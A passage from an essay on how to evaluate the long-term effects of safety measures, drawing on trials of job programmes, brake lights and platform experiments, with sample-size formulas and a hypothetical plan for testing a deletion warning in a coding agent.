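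That is reassuring for a company that only needs to choose the better version of a page. It is less useful for safety, where the size of the effect often determines whether a measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. At Pinterest, notification badges at first raised the number of daily users by 7 percent, and later by 2.5 percent. The effect was still positive, but it had shrunk by nearly two thirds.

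An alternative, described in *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), is to predict a new experiment's long-term effect from its early results and a large store of completed experiments. This requires past experiments that ran long enough and resemble the new one. Sigerson and colleagues note that few platforms have a large, representative set of long experiments, and conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term test. A company with thousands of completed tests of buttons and rankings may have no long test of a safety warning.

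### People who decline and pilots that win

To limit selection, evaluators can draw sites at random from everywhere the measure will eventually apply and record which ones refuse. They should do the same with individuals. The French job-placement trial described below is a good model because its researchers knew who had turned down the offer and asked why. Of the job seekers who were offered help, 35 percent took part. Of those who didn't, 46 percent already had a job or were about to start one, and about 17 percent thought the programme useless or too time-consuming.

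People's reasons for not taking part affect the forecast. Those who have found work would gain little from a compulsory programme, while those who doubt its value might gain something. Results should also cover everyone who was offered the measure, including people who later switch it off. Simionato and colleagues simulated extra advertisements that raised clicks at first and had almost no long-term effect on the users who stayed. But the ads also drove users away, so their total effect was clearly negative. A warning that annoys people into disabling it could likewise look harmless if the results cover only those who keep it on.

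A company should repeat a winning pilot before trusting the size of its effect, and the repeat should include enough people to detect a smaller effect. In the earlier example of ten equally good designs, the winner seemed to cut mistakes by 9.6 points, but the true reduction was 5. A repeat sized to detect a 9.6-point reduction would have about 220 people per group and only a 28 percent chance of detecting the true effect. About 900 people per group would raise that chance to 80 percent.

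### Varying coverage between communities

To measure ecological effects, an evaluation has to vary coverage. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012) for a French programme that helped young graduates find work. They suspected that the people it helped were taking jobs from others.

They sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned the areas to offer the programme to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers, and then chose at random who would get the offer. Eight months later, they compared people who had been out of work at the start:

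| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of six months or more | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with others in areas with the programme | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Not offered help, compared with areas without the programme | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| Offered help, compared with areas without the programme | +1.0 | +0.4 |

*Differences in percentage points. The last row adds the first two.*

An ordinary trial would have reported only the gain in the first row. Much of that gain seems to have come from making people who were not offered help worse off, and the net benefit in the last row is too small to distinguish from zero. Of the two losses in the second row, the first could easily be due to chance, and the second is significant only at the 10 percent level.

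The trial was also too weak to show whether the losses grew with coverage. Eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers, so raising coverage among them from 25 to 75 percent changed the share of all young job seekers who were offered the program by 9.5 points, and many of those offered it declined. A company that tests an AI warning has a similar problem if its product supplies only a small part of the warnings its users see. Even showing the warning to every user would then barely change the overall mix of warnings they see.

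Evaluators can measure some ecological effects without separate communities. If a label on one image changes how people judge the next, a platform can measure the effect by varying the share of labelled images in each person's feed. Evaluators need separate communities when people affect each other, as when colleagues copy each other's habits. A company can also prepare for a time when users see many notices by testing a new warning alongside the others it plans to release.

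### How many people a test needs

Small effects need very large tests. Let *p₁* be the share of people who make a mistake without the measure and *p₂* the share with it. For an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, each group needs about:

**7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²**

The third brake light reduced rear impacts by about 35 percent in the fleet trials and 4 percent in the long run. For reductions of those sizes, the formula gives:

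| Mistakes without the measure | To detect a 35 percent reduction | To detect a 4 percent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 people | 970 | 87,000 |
| 1 in 100 people | 10,500 | 950,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 people | 106,000 | 9,600,000 |

*People needed in each group.*

Detecting the smaller effect takes about 90 times as many people. If mistakes are common (10 in 100) and the true reduction is 4 percent, a test with 970 people per group would find a significant result only about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than it would if the measure did nothing. So a long follow-up designed around the pilot's effect could easily miss a smaller effect that still justifies the measure. Planting test items reduces the number of people needed, because everyone then faces a risky choice during the test.

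### Withholding protection

A holdout leaves some people without a measure that probably works. When nearly everyone else has the measure, the holdout can be about half the size given in the table, because the group with the measure is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty to the comparison. Detecting a 4 percent reduction from 10 mistakes per 100 people takes a holdout of about 44,000 people, who would make about 180 more mistakes than if they had the measure. Detecting a 35 percent reduction takes about 580 people, who would make about 20 more mistakes.

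A holdout for a strong measure can be small and short, and continuing it is hard to justify once the measure's effect is clear. Holdouts are easier to defend when the effect may have faded, because the measure may by then be taking up people's time without protecting them. Introducing the measure to groups at different dates also leaves fewer people unprotected for long, since everyone eventually gets it.

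Companies have run experiments that withhold protective measures from some users for years. Sigerson and colleagues describe a randomly chosen group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer safeguards against clickbait and pages made mainly to show ads. After one month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. A one-month test would have made the safeguards look bad for business. The experiment also exposed people to poorer content for two years. Where the possible harm is serious, as with advice about suicide, a company should compare two versions of a protection instead of leaving anyone without it.

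### When the system changes during the test

AI companies often replace a model within months, so a long test will probably span several versions. If all groups get each new version on the same day, the comparison stays fair, but the warning's effect may still change because a better model makes fewer mistakes for the warning to help users catch. The company can measure that change by giving the new version to a random half of each group first. It can also use the same set of planted mistakes throughout, so that a change in the score reflects users' behaviour rather than the model's.

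An intervention can also change the system it is deployed in. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed some users celebrity videos urging them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent. The evidence suggests that the recommendation algorithm learned from the responses that many of these users liked celebrity videos, and showed them more of those videos. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

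An AI assistant may learn from how users respond to a warning. If the same model also serves the holdout group, which doesn't see the warning, that group no longer shows what would have happened without the warning. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping data from the test out of training until the test ends.

### A launch plan for one warning

A hypothetical coding agent already asks users to approve commands. Its developer wants to add a red warning to any command that might delete files outside the current project. In a pilot, users blocked 34 percent of planted dangerous commands with the warning and 14 percent without it, an effect of 20 percentage points. Repeating the pilot gave a similar result.

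The developer recruits 180 client companies with 200 users each, sorts them into 60 sets of three similar companies, and assigns the three at random:

| Companies | Weeks 0 to 25 | From week 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nobody has the warning | Nobody has the warning |
| 60 | A random half of users have it | Everyone has it |
| 60 | Everyone has it | Everyone has it |

The companies without the warning serve as the holdout for at most a year. All 180 companies also get the other notices planned for the coming year, so that the evaluation tests the warning alongside the notices it will later compete with.

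The main outcome is the share of planted dangerous commands that users block. Each user gets only one such command, because more would teach them to expect a test. It arrives in week 0, 4, 8 or 26, chosen at random. The commands never run, and users agree to occasional tests in advance. The developer also tracks how often users block safe commands, since a warning that makes users block everything is no improvement.

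The exposure log records every warning or other prompt each user sees, how long it stays open and what the user does. It also records the model version and whether the user has switched prompts off. Users who switch prompts off stay in the results, and any planted command they would have approved automatically counts as approved.

At 30 seconds per planted command, the test takes 300 hours of users' time. The holdout does more harm, because its users don't see the warning. If each of its 12,000 users meets a truly dangerous command once in ten years, the group will meet 1,200 in a year. If the warning lowers the approval rate by 8 percentage points, users in the holdout will approve about 96 more of these commands than they would with the warning. To limit the damage, the developer automatically blocks the most destructive commands for everyone.

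The decision depends mainly on week 26, when 3,000 users in the companies with full coverage and 3,000 in the holdout get their planted command. Colleagues tend to behave alike, so 50 users from one company provide less information than 50 unrelated people. With a correlation of 0.02 between colleagues, the variance is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times as large as it would be for unrelated people. An effect of 8 points would then have bounds of about 5.3 to 10.7.

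Before the test, the developer decides that the warning is worth its interruptions only if it blocks at least 5 additional dangerous commands in every 100. If the lower bound in week 26 is above 5 points, the developer gives the warning to all other clients. If the upper bound is below 5, the developer redesigns it. If 5 falls between the bounds, the developer continues the test to week 52 and plants a second command for each user.

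Suppose the effect is only 2 points, and experienced users block 16 percent of the planted commands. The developer looks at the companies where half the users have just received the warning. If these newcomers block 34 percent, habituation is the likely cause, and showing the warning less often or varying its design may help. If the newcomers also block only 16 percent, a new design could lose its effect just as quickly, and it may be better to have software block more commands automatically. If the effect was already 2 points in week 0, the volunteers in the pilots probably responded more than other users do, so the developer needs a different way to reach everyone else.
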